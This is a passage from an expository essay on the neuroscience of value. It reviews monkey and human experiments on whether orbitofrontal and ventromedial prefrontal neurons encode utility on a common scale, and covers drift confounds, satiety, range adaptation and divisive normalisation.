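A neuron can also be classified as a value neuron without tracking anything in the task. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed this for the striatum in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018). Many researchers believed that cells there encode action values, the rewards an animal expects from each action. In the usual experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions whose chances of reward change only occasionally. The experimenters estimate both action values on each trial from the animal's past choices and rewards. They then count a cell as an action-value neuron if its firing is significantly related to exactly one of the two values. Studies using such methods had reported that 12% to 40% of striatal cells qualified, depending on how strict the threshold was.

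Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein first simulated neurons that encoded an action value. The test identified only 42% of them, largely because firing is noisy. They then simulated 20,000 neurons that had nothing to do with the task. Each neuron's firing rate started at 2.5 spikes a second and drifted by a small random step up or down on every trial. They paired the firing of these neurons with choices and rewards from the earlier simulation, and the test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons too. When they removed the drift, the figure fell to just under 10%, about what two tests with a 5% error rate should produce.

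This happens because the standard test treats trials as independent. Suppose an action yields more reward in the first half of a session than in the second. The animal's estimate of the action's value starts high and later falls, so it will correlate with the firing of any neuron that happens to slow down during the session. The test counts nearly 200 trials as separate pieces of evidence that the two are related, although each has only declined slowly once. Economists know this problem from comparing quantities that drift over the years, which often seem related when they aren't.

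Neurons can be misclassified even without drift. Some cells may encode a policy, a tendency to choose one action over the other, which rises with the value of one action and falls with the value of the other. A policy cell's activity should therefore be related to both action values, but if noise hides one relationship, the test detects only the other and misclassifies the cell as an action-value neuron. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out that an animal can learn such a policy without calculating action values.

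When they applied a stricter method to recordings from the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, they could not detect action values in cells previously classified as encoding them. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) accepts that a genuine relationship between firing and value is hard to prove when both change slowly but, as its title indicates, argues that the signals are real.

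Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein limited their claim to action values in the striatum. Their main objection, that slow drift in a neuron's firing can be mistaken for a value signal, has less force against the juice experiment, where the offers change abruptly from trial to trial. The offer may go from one drop of apple juice to six, and a slowly drifting neuron cannot follow that change. The objection is more serious when value itself changes slowly, as it does when an animal fills up on a juice.

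### Changing the monkey's appetite

Appetite can change how much an animal values a juice even though the juice stays the same. As a monkey gets tired of a drink, a neuron that encodes value should respond to it less, while a neuron that encodes sweetness should respond as before. Edmund Rolls and colleagues found an effect of this kind long before the juice experiment. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes their work on OFC neurons that respond to smells associated with particular rewards. These responses weakened after the animal had drunk its fill of the matching juice.

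*Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021) used monkeys' choices to measure how much value a juice had lost, which those earlier studies had not done. The experimenters offered options that could each contain two juices, so that more of one could make up for the monkey's declining interest in the other. If each option had held only one juice, a monkey that had had enough of one might always have taken the other, and the experimenters would never have found a point of indifference.

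In a typical test, one option was 0.6 millilitres of blackcurrant juice. The other was 0.3 millilitres of grape juice plus some blackcurrant, and the experimenters adjusted the blackcurrant until the monkey chose each option half the time. At first the mixed option needed 0.1 millilitres of blackcurrant, so the grape juice was worth the other 0.5 millilitres. As the monkey drank, it required more blackcurrant in the mixed option. If it needed 0.3 millilitres, the same amount of grape juice would be worth only 0.3 millilitres of blackcurrant. The two monkeys made 74,659 choices with eight pairs of liquids. They tired of water and most of the juices faster than of blackcurrant, but of peach juice more slowly.

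Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* explains that, in earlier experiments, a single neuron responded similarly to two options the monkey liked equally, even though they contained different amounts of juice. After the monkey had drunk enough grape juice, two options it had once liked equally were no longer equally good, and the chosen value responses of orbitofrontal neurons changed accordingly.

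Simple drift in the neurons is unlikely to explain these changes, although satiety also builds up slowly. Drift would raise or lower a cell's responses to both options together, whereas satiety should open a gap between options that used to produce similar responses. The direction of the gap also depends on which juice the monkey has tired of.

Pastor-Bernier and colleagues also measured appetite without relying on choice, by timing how long monkeys licked in anticipation of a drink. Over a session, one monkey's licking before grape juice became much shorter, while its licking before blackcurrant barely changed, as its choices would suggest. This partly answers the relativity problem, because where the monkey looks, or a habit of picking one side, would not obviously affect how long it licks. A sceptic could still say that licking measures an inclination to drink, but that inclination does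 not depend on the details of one choice task.

Another way to loosen the link with choice is to record neurons when the monkey has no choice to make. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* first used choices to find which combinations of reward size and probability each of two monkeys liked equally, then showed them cues for size and probability in a task without choices. The amygdala neurons' responses reflected each animal's preferences and became equal for combinations it liked equally. Since the task involved no choices, the neurons were not registering a coming choice. However, this result doesn't show that OFC neurons would respond the same way.

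### When the offers stay the same but the choice changes

When the monkey can have one drop of grape or three of apple, it takes the grape on half of the trials and the apple on the other half, even though the regression assigns the same values to the offers every time. If the monkey chooses by comparing the activity of offer value cells, random variation in that activity should help to explain its choices. An offer value cell for grape should fire slightly more on the trials when the monkey takes the grape.

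Researchers use a number called choice probability to measure how closely variation in a cell's firing is related to the animal's choice. For a cell that fires faster when more grape is on offer, it is the chance that the cell fired more on a trial when the monkey chose grape than on a trial when the monkey chose apple. A value of 0.5 means the firing variation and the choice are unrelated. *Neuronal variability in orbitofrontal cortex during economic decisions* (Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, 2015) reports a small relationship between offer value cells and choice. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis reports that variability in choice is correlated with variability in the firing of all three groups of cells.

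A cell can contribute to a monkey's choice even if its firing only weakly predicts that choice. Suppose the monkey's brain chooses by adding up the firing of 100 equally important cells that vary independently. Each cell's firing will correlate at only 0.1 with the total, so even a perfect record of one cell would reveal little about the choice.

The activity of cells in the same area usually doesn't vary independently. If a cell that plays no part in the decision tends to rise and fall with cells that do, it will also predict the choice. A cell's choice probability therefore depends both on what the cell contributes and on how its variation relates to that of its neighbours. Researchers need a mathematical model of the whole population to separate the two. Correlations between a cell's activity and the choice are still better evidence than a fit to average choices, because the experimenters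 did not build them into the measure of value. Only an intervention, such as electrical stimulation, could show that the cells cause the choice.

### Whether there are dedicated value cells

Padoa-Schioppa's method assigns each cell to the variable that explains it best, so the cells could appear specialised even if most responded to a mixture of variables. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, tested whether OFC cells specialise. They offered monkeys up to eight drops of juice, which the monkeys could earn by keeping their eyes on a point for several seconds or turn down by looking away. The researchers recorded 410 units, some single cells and others small groups that the electrode could not separate. They found no statistical evidence that units preferred a single variable. Many responded both to the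 size of the offer and to whether the monkey accepted it.

The activity of the population as a whole nevertheless distinguished value from choice. Suppose one cell's firing rate rises by two for each extra drop offered and by one more if the monkey accepts. A second cell's rate also rises by two for each extra drop but falls by one if the monkey accepts. Adding the two rates cancels the effect of the choice and leaves the value of the offer, while subtracting one from the other cancels the value and leaves the choice. A cell that received input from both, through connections of suitable strength, could compute either the sum or the difference.

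Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, raise a harder problem for the standard account. They gave two monkeys choices between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery. Each option appeared as two coloured bars, one for sweetness and one for probability. In some colours a taller bar meant a better drink or a better chance of getting it, and in others it meant the opposite. The monkeys chose less accurately when the two options' bars for the same attribute followed opposite rules, but not when the sweetness and probability bars of a single option did. This suggests that, at least some of the time, they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability instead of first working out what each option was worth.

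The recordings from 322 OFC cells supported the same conclusion. At any moment, only about 10% of cells varied with both the sweetness and the probability of the chosen option as an overall value signal should, while 20% to 30% varied with just one attribute. Early in a trial, many cells distinguished the better sweetness from the worse, or the better probability from the worse, regardless of which option the monkey would choose. About half a second later, cells more commonly distinguished the chosen option's attributes from those of the rejected one. Firing also depended on what the monkey was looking at. While it looked at a sweetness bar, for example, cells responded to that sweetness, and the sweetness of the other option shifted their firing in the opposite direction. The probability attached to the same drink had no such effect.

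In *Compare first, evaluate later* (2025), Hayden writes that this may reverse a central assumption of neuroeconomics, that people and animals first combine an option's features into one value and then compare the values. This also casts some doubt on older reports of value cells. Sweeter drinks are worth more, so the activity of a cell that tracked only sweetness would correlate with a drink's overall value. Researchers who did not vary sweetness and probability separately could easily mistake such a cell for a value cell.

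The finding may not extend to all choices. Perkins and Rich showed each attribute as a separate bar, which makes it easy to compare options one attribute at a time. A choice between apple and grape juice doesn't make this easy. Both sets of results could be correct for the cells recorded if OFC compares attributes when the task allows it and whole options when it doesn't. That would still count against the idea that the brain always chooses by comparing overall values.

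Other recent work supports the older view. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes 20 artificial neural networks trained independently on choice tasks. All of them developed offer value, chosen value and choice units. This suggests that the three cell types are a natural solution to such tasks, and makes it less likely that they are just a product of how researchers sorted the monkeys' neurons. It doesn't show that monkeys' brains arrived at the same solution.

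*The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Livi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier study in mice that found different decision variables in different layers of OFC and suggested that values are compared in layer 5. The earlier study allowed each cell only one variable, while the new analysis allows several and looks for the smallest set that explains the cell's firing. According to the paper, the layered organisation appears with either method, so the proposed circuit could be right even if Padoa-Schioppa's three groups of cells are not sharply separated.

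It makes little difference to a realist whether value is encoded by specialised cells or by a pattern across many, but a pattern is harder to identify. Kimmel and colleagues found one by weighting each unit by how strongly its firing varied with the offer, and enough units with adjustable weights can yield many quantities that the animal never uses. They checked that the signals were stronger and more specific than the general properties of the population would produce by chance, which makes a statistical accident unlikely. Still, there may be no other cells in the monkey's brain that combine the activity as the researchers did.

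## Whether different goods are valued on one neural scale

The monkeys in the juice experiments compared one drink with another. A common currency, meaning a single scale for the values of unlike goods, should also cover things as different as a snack, a book and a sum of money. Most of the evidence about such goods comes from human brain scans.

### More than a shared location

Suppose activity at one spot in vmPFC rises with the value of both snacks and cash, but by 3 units for every euro a snack is worth to the person and only 1 unit for every euro of cash. The activity would correlate perfectly with the value of each good. Yet a person who always chose the option with the stronger signal would take a snack worth €1 (a signal of 3) over €2 in cash (a signal of 2).

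In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) require that equally desirable rewards produce equal activity, not just activity in the same brain region. The neural signals for snacks and cash must therefore have the same zero and the same unit.

### Food, objects and money in the scanner

Chib and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, scanned people making real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and gambles for money. Activity in vmPFC correlated with the value people placed on items in each category, and one area within it correlated with value in all three. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2010), in *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards*, found partly overlapping vmPFC activity when people expected to win or lose money and when they expected apple juice or an unpleasant salty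 taste.

Neither result establishes an exchange rate between goods. Levy and Glimcher (2011) looked for one between money and food in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*. Activity in part of the hypothalamus, a structure deep in the brain, mainly tracked the value of food, while activity in the posterior cingulate cortex mainly tracked the value of money. Areas in vmPFC and the striatum tracked both, but only vmPFC represented the two on a common scale. The researchers suggest that partly separate networks for different rewards feed into a shared one.

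In a 2012 meta-analysis, Levy and Glimcher took thirteen imaging studies, found the point in each where activity followed value most strongly, and marked these points on one template brain. The points lay close together in vmPFC and the neighbouring OFC, although the rewards ranged from money and food to reputation and attractive faces. Levy and Glimcher concluded that a small part of this region tracks subjective value in a common currency.

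The agreement is impressive, but it mostly concerns location. The snack and cash signals in the example above would also have produced two points in the same place. Levy and Glimcher counted only two experiments that had shown equal activity for equally desirable rewards, one comparing money with food and the other comparing money with time spent looking at attractive faces. They also acknowledge that every experiment they surveyed involved money, so none tested, say, food against faces.

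The overlap does not always appear in vmPFC. *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* reports a shared response in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, to goods bought for pleasure and goods bought for use.

### Testing for a shared code

A scanner measures activity in voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain many neurons. Activity in a voxel can therefore track the value of both food and money even if separate neurons respond to each. Researchers also usually blur the scans by several millimetres and average them across people, which can make neighbouring areas appear to overlap.

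Researchers can learn more by looking at patterns across several voxels. Here is a made-up case with two:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value item of either kind | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High-value food | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| High-value money, if the code is shared | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| High-value money, if the codes are separate | 10 | 14 | 12 |

The average rises with value in every case. Suppose a computer program, called a decoder, learns to recognise high-value food from the activity in voxel 1. It will also recognise high-value money if the code is shared, but not if the codes are separate.

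A team in Dublin and California ran this test on 13 people, using 120 snacks, sums of money and trinkets such as books and DVDs. Each person bid between €0 and €4 for an 80% chance of getting each item. The uncertainty gave people a reason to consider what a sum of money was worth to them instead of bidding its face value. After the scan, the researchers picked one trial from each category and drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the random price, not their own bid, and received the 80% chance. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

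The researchers first removed the overall rise and fall of activity with value, so that the decoder had to rely on finer patterns. They then trained it to separate high-value from low-value items in one category and tested it on another. In a part of vmPFC just above the orbital surface, the decoder succeeded in all six pairings of training and test categories. Lower down, in medial OFC, some patterns predicted value only within one category, with food towards the back and trinkets towards the front. The researchers found no such pattern for money.

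People pressed a button for every bid except zero, so the decoder might have been detecting preparation for the press instead of value. The shared pattern remained when the team left out the zero bids, though the statistical evidence was weaker. It also appeared in earlier scans in which people pressed a button on every trial.

These results make it unlikely that the overlap comes only from separate codes in the same place, at least at the resolution of a scanner. They don't establish an exchange rate between snacks and money, because the researchers split each category into high and low at its own midpoint, so "high" meant high for a snack or high for a sum of money. A signal that reflected only how good an item was for its category would pass the test. Such a signal would be equally strong for the best snack and the largest sum, even if the person much preferred the money.

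Decoders can also help rule out that a signal depends on how an offer looks. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, had people choose between a safe option and a lottery, which they either saw or heard. A decoder trained on the lotteries people saw could predict the value of the ones they heard, and vice versa. Activity in visual and auditory cortex also varied with value, but only for lotteries presented in the matching sense. A correlation with value is therefore not enough to show that a region holds a common currency.

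### Salience, confidence and identity

All the items in the Dublin experiment were things people might want. Better items are also more salient, meaning that they matter more and attract more attention, so a signal that tracks salience could be mistaken for one that tracks value on a common scale. Unpleasant outcomes can distinguish the two, because a $100 fine is salient, like a $100 prize, but has negative value.

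Some supposed value areas seem to respond to salience. Bartra and colleagues (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 imaging studies and found a set of regions where studies reported both positive and negative effects of value more often than chance. We would expect this pattern if those regions became active for both very good and very bad things.

In *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017) designed an experiment to separate salience from value. Eighteen people saw shapes that predicted monetary gains, monetary losses, pleasant faces or electric shocks to the ankle, each at four strengths. They rated each shape from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), and the outcome followed on a third of trials. The researchers measured value by the rating and salience by the rating's squared distance from the neutral point,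 5. Shapes rated 1 and 9 therefore had opposite values but the same salience, 16.

Activity in vmPFC varied with value but showed no significant effect of salience, while activity in the ventral striatum varied with both. With only 18 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect of salience in vmPFC, but salience alone seems unlikely to explain the result. *Appetitive and Aversive Goal Values Are Encoded in the Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex* reports similar evidence. Participants bid for the right to eat foods they liked or to avoid eating foods they disliked, and activity in one area of medial OFC correlated with both kinds of value.

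Zhang and colleagues also provide some evidence on the exchange rate. After they controlled for value and salience, average activity in the value areas did not depend on whether the cue stood for money, faces or shocks. A common scale predicts this, although a study with so small a sample could easily miss a difference. The study measured value by ratings of pleasantness, so the result does not depend on people's choices.

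Confidence can also be mistaken for value, since people offered only attractive options would tend to be most confident about the best ones. Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, offered 28 people combinations of money and painful shocks. While people considered an offer, vmPFC activity followed its value and their decision. When they committed to a decision, it followed their confidence instead, which was highest for offers that were clearly good or clearly bad. What vmPFC seems to encode can therefore depend on when researchers measure it.

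Another problem arises if the activity identifies the outcome. Hayden and Niv cite work by Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2013), who separated the outcome people expected from its value and found that OFC activity tracked the outcome, not the value. Zhang and colleagues found that patterns in vmPFC distinguished the four categories of outcome alongside the value signal. Information about the outcome does not count against a common scale, and may be needed to build one. The value of salted peanuts depends on whether a person is short of salt or thirsty, so the brain has to combine what the food is with what the body needs.

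Still, a decoder can appear to detect value when neurons encode only the identity of each outcome. Rich and Wallis (2016) showed monkeys pictures that promised 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, with two pictures for each amount. A decoder could identify the amount on offer from activity in OFC. Hayden and Niv object that the cells might have encoded four separate outcomes. A decoder could learn to distinguish the four just as well even if the activity didn't represent 0.30 as more than 0.18.

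### Adding two offers together

Hayden and Niv's test addresses this objection by comparing a new pair of 0.1-millilitre cues with a single 0.2-millilitre cue. Because the pair is new, the cells cannot have learned a response to it as a separate outcome. Recording from many cells at once would help, because researchers could train a decoder on single cues and apply it to the first trial with the pair.

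A value cell should respond to the total juice that two cues predict, not add its firing rates for each cue. Suppose a cell fires 10 times a second for the 0.1 cue and 14 times for the 0.2 cue, because each extra drop is worth less than the one before. If it is a value cell, it should fire 14 times a second for a pair of 0.1 cues, since together they predict as much juice as the 0.2 cue. A cell that responded to the two pictures separately and added the results would fire 20 times.

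The experimenters would also need to check that the monkey understood the offer. If it took the pair to mean 0.1 millilitres, even a cell that tracked value perfectly would fail the test. They could find out by letting the monkey choose between the pair and the single 0.2-millilitre cue.

A cell that passed the test could still be tracking the volume of juice. The recordings by Pastor-Bernier and colleagues are better for distinguishing volume from value. Their monkey was at first indifferent between 0.6 millilitres of blackcurrant juice and a bundle of two juices totalling only 0.4 millilitres, so a cell that tracked volume should respond differently to the two options, while a value cell should respond equally.

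Once the experimenters had found a bundle as good as the 0.6 millilitres of blackcurrant, they used it as the new standard to find another, and repeated this for many bundles. On a graph with grape juice on one axis and blackcurrant on the other, the equally good bundles form an indifference curve. For one monkey, the experimenters estimated each curve from about 35 such points, and each point from 80 choices. A value cell should fire at the same rate for every bundle on a curve and at a different rate for bundles on a better or worse curve.

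Before the monkeys had drunk much, their indifference curves were bowed, so the amount of blackcurrant a monkey would give up for a little more grape depended on how much of each it already had. If a cell's firing rose by a fixed amount for each drop of either juice, its lines of equal firing would be straight and would not match these curves. As the monkeys' appetites changed, the cells' responses to the value of the chosen option followed the new curves. A response to one flavour or to total volume would not easily explain this.

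The bundle recordings do not replace the additivity test. The monkeys made tens of thousands of choices between bundles, so they had plenty of time to learn about the combinations. The experimenters also used the monkeys' choices to decide which bundles were equally good, whereas the additivity test relies on the fact that 0.1 plus 0.1 equals 0.2, which doesn't depend on choices. An experiment could combine the strengths of both by showing a monkey cues for two different juices that it had never seen together, then comparing the response to the pair with the response to a familiar drink of equal value.

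*Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (Spurrett, 2014) describes experiments in which Shizgal and Conover gave rats a choice between tasty rewards and direct electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats valued a combination of the two at approximately the sum of their separate values. This is good evidence that rats can trade one kind of reward against another, but it is evidence about behaviour and does not identify a neural signal that adds the two.

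### Whether options need a common scale to compete

Shizgal and Conover drew the much stronger conclusion that, for choice to be orderly, the utility of competing resources "must be represented on a single, common dimension". *Representations of Value in the Brain* similarly calls a common scale a central axiom of economic models of choice, and argues that anyone who accepts it should expect to find abstract values somewhere in the nervous system. If this is right, we can use the experiments to find where the scale is, but hardly to test whether it exists.

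An animal has one body, so it can't eat and flee at the same time. The two actions have to compete for control, and it seems intuitive that they can only compete if each has some amount of the same quantity, such as strength or value.

Spurrett gives a counterexample. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it meets, including other slugs and their eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them, because egg-laying releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. An observer could say that the slug values its offspring above a meal, but egg-laying takes priority over feeding without anything in the slug representing the value of either activity.

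Activities can compete without being ranked. Suppose fleeing suppresses feeding, feeding suppresses mating, and mating suppresses fleeing. One activity wins in each pair, but no set of values could put all three in order. Such an animal would not choose in an orderly way, but the argument then depends on orderly choices, which a ranked list could also produce.

Spurrett distinguishes two meanings of "common currency". It can mean a pattern in an animal's behaviour, or a part of the process that produces the behaviour. The slug's behaviour fits a currency of the first kind, reproductive success. A traditional chess program has one of the second kind, since it scores each position and uses the scores to pick a move. Spurrett counts a currency as part of the process only if internal states carry information about the options' values and the mechanism that selects actions uses this information.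 Decoders can show that the information is present, but not that anything in the brain uses it.

In a reply to Spurrett, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) accepts part of the argument. He holds that there must be a "functional bottleneck" where the candidates for action compete, though probably not in a single place in the brain. He would rather avoid the dispute over whether this bottleneck amounts to representation. A realist about utility cannot avoid it so easily, because the candidates might compete only as stronger and weaker tendencies to move, and the strength of a tendency could depend on habit or on the other candidates as well as on value.

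The argument for a common scale is stronger as an inference from particular behaviour than as a proof. A hormone that shuts the mouth cannot explain why rats trade a certain amount of sugar for a certain amount of stimulation and add the two together. A brain could store a separate exchange rate for every pair of rewards, but a common scale would be simpler. Spurrett rejects the idea that all orderly behaviour needs an internal currency, but he later argued in *The Descent of Preferences* (2018) that evolution had good reason to produce internal states that stand for expected utilities.

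Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that people have a universal scale of value. Their example is a university choosing between two job candidates. Candidate A has the better citation record, with an h-index of 62 against 40, and candidate B has the better teaching score, 7 out of 10 against 4. The university can easily compare them as researchers or as teachers. Walasek and Brown call research and teaching "covering values", each of which supplies a common currency for a particular purpose. They deny that there is a further scale on which 22 points of h-index can be weighed against 3 points of teaching.

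Walasek and Brown point out that people are bad at trade-offs between different goods. For example, what people will pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have available. Utility theory allows for some of this, since a coin is worth less to someone with many coins, but the effect should be slight when the sums barely change a person's wealth. Walasek and Brown also think their view explains why preferences reverse when the situation changes, because people may have switched from one covering value to another. A defender of the common scale could answer that the weights on the scale had changed. The two accounts are hard to separate unless researchers can establish which purpose a person has in mind before the choice.

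This matters for the imaging results because the tasks usually supplied a covering value. The bidders in Dublin had to give every snack, book and gamble a price in euros. Zhang's participants had to place faces, shocks and money on one nine-point line. Hayden and Niv accept that brains can compute values to compare apples with oranges when they need to, but doubt that they do so routinely. In *Economic value in the Brain*, Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) based their meta-analysis on auctions like the Dublin one, because mixing tasks might distort which regions appear to encode value. This precaution is sensible, but it limits the evidence to people who are naming prices.

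Choices in which neither option is money, and nobody asks for a price or a rating, would be more informative. In a 2014 blog post on the meta-analysis, Spurrett suggests also testing goods that some people say they would not trade for any amount of something else. If they mean it, the smallest amount of the protected good should produce a stronger signal than any amount of the other good, with a gap between the two ranges of signals.

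## Whether the neural scale is the scale of utility

A brain signal could rank snacks, books and money on one scale even if the gaps between its values did not match the gaps in utility. Firing rates have a fixed zero and unit, but utility has neither, so to compare them researchers need a linking rule that converts firing rates into utilities.

### Choosing a linking rule

Suppose a cell's firing rises above its baseline by 10 spikes a second for an offer of one drop of juice and by 20 for two drops. The monkey can have one drop for certain, or toss a coin for two drops or nothing. What the cell's activity implies about the monkey's choice depends on the linking rule:

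| Linking rule | Utility of 0, 1 and 2 drops | Expected utility of the toss | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility is the rate | 0, 10, 20 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Utility is the rate squared | 0, 100, 400 | 200 | The toss |
| Utility is the square root of the rate | 0, 3.2, 4.5 | 2.2 | The certain drop |

The same firing rates fit a monkey that doesn't mind risk, one that seeks it and one that avoids it.

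This makes a match too easy to find. If a signal puts a set of rewards in the right order, some rising curve will always convert its firing rates into the correct utilities. The claim that the spacing matches (premise 5) can fail only if researchers choose the rule for converting rates into utilities before they see the data, or fit it to some rewards and test it on others. They could choose the rule using the cell's response to the coin toss. If utility is the rate, the toss should raise firing by 10, just as one drop does. If utility is the rate squared, the toss should raise firing by about 14, because 14 squared is about 200. Whichever rule fits the toss must then fit other gambles too.

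One justification for the straight line that neuroeconomists usually assume is how later stages of the brain might use the signal. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) models a choice between two juices by adding up the firing of the offer value cells for each juice and comparing the totals. An extra spike from a given cell then counts the same whether the cell is firing slowly or fast. The model also subtracts baseline firing, assuming it plays no part in the decision, so zero on the scale means an offer of no juice. The model is reasonable, but the recordings don't establish that the brain adds firing rates in this way.

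The recordings do show that OFC cells respond to juice in nearly a straight line. Across 447 responses, Rustichini and colleagues found that some curves bent upwards and others downwards, with only a slight upward bend on average. The task did not favour straight lines. In nearly every session, at least one of the two juices on offer came as a single drop. If a drop of juice A is worth two drops of juice B, the monkey would do best with B cells that stay silent below two drops and fire at their maximum above two. The real cells responded gradually instead. The original method for classifying cells had considered only straight lines, so the researchers repeated it with these step-shaped responses included. Straight lines still explained the firing better.

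However, firing that follows the amount of juice in a straight line need not follow utility the same way. The experimenters varied only the amounts, not the chances of getting them, so they never measured how these monkeys ranked gambles. If the straight-line rule is correct, the monkeys should have been nearly indifferent between one drop and the coin toss. In a Cambridge experiment that offered gambles, two other monkeys liked risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large. The two sets of monkeys drank different amounts under different conditions, so the results don't contradict each other, but they leave the rule for OFC cells unconfirmed.

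### Rank, value and the alternatives

The utility of a piece of apple should not depend on what else is available. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported OFC cells whose responses to a food did seem to depend on the alternative. Their monkeys liked raisins best, then apple, then cereal. In each block of trials two of the foods alternated, and a picture showed which was coming. One cell fired before the apple when the other food was cereal, but not when it was raisins. Of 65 cells that distinguished between foods, 40 changed their responses with the pairing. Most of these responded more to whichever food of the pair the monkey preferred, and the rest to whichever it liked less.

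The cells might have encoded only rank, which would weaken the case for realism because ranks don't show how far apart values are. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai prefer to explain the result by range adaptation, in which a cell adjusts its sensitivity to the spread of values on offer. Apple was the worst food in the raisin block and the best in the cereal block, so a cell that used its full range of firing in both would respond differently to apple in each. With only two foods in a block, rank and adjusted value predict much the same firing. Separating them requires rewards of intermediate value, such as the graded amounts in the juice experiments, where firing rose steadily with value.

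Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested the effect of alternatives more directly in 2008. Padoa-Schioppa (2010), in *Choices, Values and Neurons*, describes recordings from 557 neurons over 124 sessions in which monkeys chose between three juices, offered in pairs. A cell that tracked the value of juice C responded the same way whether the other juice was A or B, a property Padoa-Schioppa calls menu invariance.

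Menu invariance could help explain why choices are usually transitive. Suppose a monkey treats one drop of juice A as equal to two of B, and one of B as equal to three of C. If each juice has a fixed value, the monkey must treat one drop of A as equal to six of C. If a monkey took A over B, B over C and C over A, it could be choosing by value only if some juice's value changed with the other juice on offer. So if the cells' responses to each juice don't depend on the other juice, and the monkey chooses by comparing those responses, its choices will be transitive, apart from noise.

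These results are compatible with range adaptation because replacing the other juice on a trial does not change the recent range of apple juice amounts. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that cells begin to adapt from one trial to the next but seem to need at least 10 to 20 trials to adapt fully.

### Range adaptation and its correction

In 937 offer value responses, Padoa-Schioppa found that firing followed roughly this formula:

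firing rate = *c* + *d* × (*V* / range of *V*),

where *c* is the baseline, *V* is the value of the offer, and *d* is the difference between the cell's lowest and highest rates. Take a cell with a baseline of 5 and a *d* of 20. If offers range from 0 to 5 drops, five drops make it fire 25 times a second. If they range from 0 to 10, the same five drops make it fire only 15 times.

This would distort choices if the brain simply compared the firing of cells for different juices. Rustichini and colleagues give an example in which offers of juice A run from 0 to 2 drops and offers of B from 0 to 5. One drop of A is halfway up its range and produces the same firing as 2.5 drops of B. If the experimenter raises the maximum for B to 10, one drop of A produces the same firing as 5 drops of B. The monkey would then demand twice as much B for a drop of A, merely because the range of B had changed. Multiplying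 every utility by the same number would not change the monkey's choices, but here only the scale for B changes.

To see whether preferences shift in this way, the researchers halved or doubled the range of one juice partway through each of 220 sessions. If monkeys compared uncorrected firing rates, the relative value of the juices should have differed by a factor of about two between the two parts of a session. The average ratio between the parts was 1.006. If monkeys do choose by comparing the firing rates of offer value cells, something after those cells must correct for the change in range. Rustichini and colleagues propose that the cells' connections to the next stage strengthen in proportion to the range. When the range doubles, each drop of juice adds half as many spikes, but each spike would have twice the effect. As of 2017, this prediction had not yet been tested.

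Adapting and then correcting makes choices more reliable because firing is noisy, and a cell that uses its full range for the current offers separates them more clearly. The model predicts that choices should become less consistent as the range of values widens, because the same firing has to cover more values. In 164 sessions, consistency fell as the range widened, with correlations of −0.41 in one monkey and −0.26 in the other. The monkeys took the less valuable offer in 8.7% of trials and lost about 5% of what they could have gained over choosing at random. The researchers estimated that if the monkeys had been only a tenth as sensitive to differences in value, they would have lost 55%.

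A realist therefore can't identify utility with the firing rate of an offer value cell, since the same rate stands for different values in different contexts. A better candidate is the cell's effect on the next stage, which depends on both its firing and the strength of its connections. The experiment did not measure this effect. The evidence that it stays constant comes from the monkeys' unchanged preferences, so the effect can't yet serve as an independent check on those preferences. An extra spike also stands for more juice when the range is wider, and experimenters have used this to test whether electrically stimulating the cells alters choice.

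The correction may be less complete in people. *Neural processes mediating contextual influences on human choice behaviour* reports that context changed people's choices, especially in those whose midbrain responses adapted more. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that a correction that lags behind adaptation might explain some biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences how much people will pay.

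### Dividing by the alternatives

Kenway Louie and Glimcher propose that some neurons represent an option's value relative to everything else on offer at that moment. The idea, called divisive normalisation, comes from research on the senses, where a cell's response to a light depends on the brightness of its surroundings. In a simple version, the signal for option 1 is

*R*₁ = *V*₁ / (*σ* + *V*₁ + *V*₂ + …),

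where the *V*s are the values of all the options and *σ* is a constant.

Suppose two options are worth 10 and 8, and *σ* is 10. Their signals are 10/28 and 8/28, or about 0.357 and 0.286, a gap of 0.071. Adding a third option worth 6 raises each denominator to 34. The first two signals fall to 0.294 and 0.235, and the gap shrinks to 0.059.

The third option multiplies both signals by the same number, 28/34, which preserves their order and relative spacing. Without noise, the chooser would still take the best option, and choices would be transitive even though the signals depended on the menu. But with independent noise in each signal, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the signal for the worse of the first two options will exceed the signal for the better one about 16% of the time when there are two options and 20% of the time when there are three. Comparisons between menus also become unreliable,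 because an option worth 10 in the larger menu produces almost the same signal as one worth 8 in the smaller.

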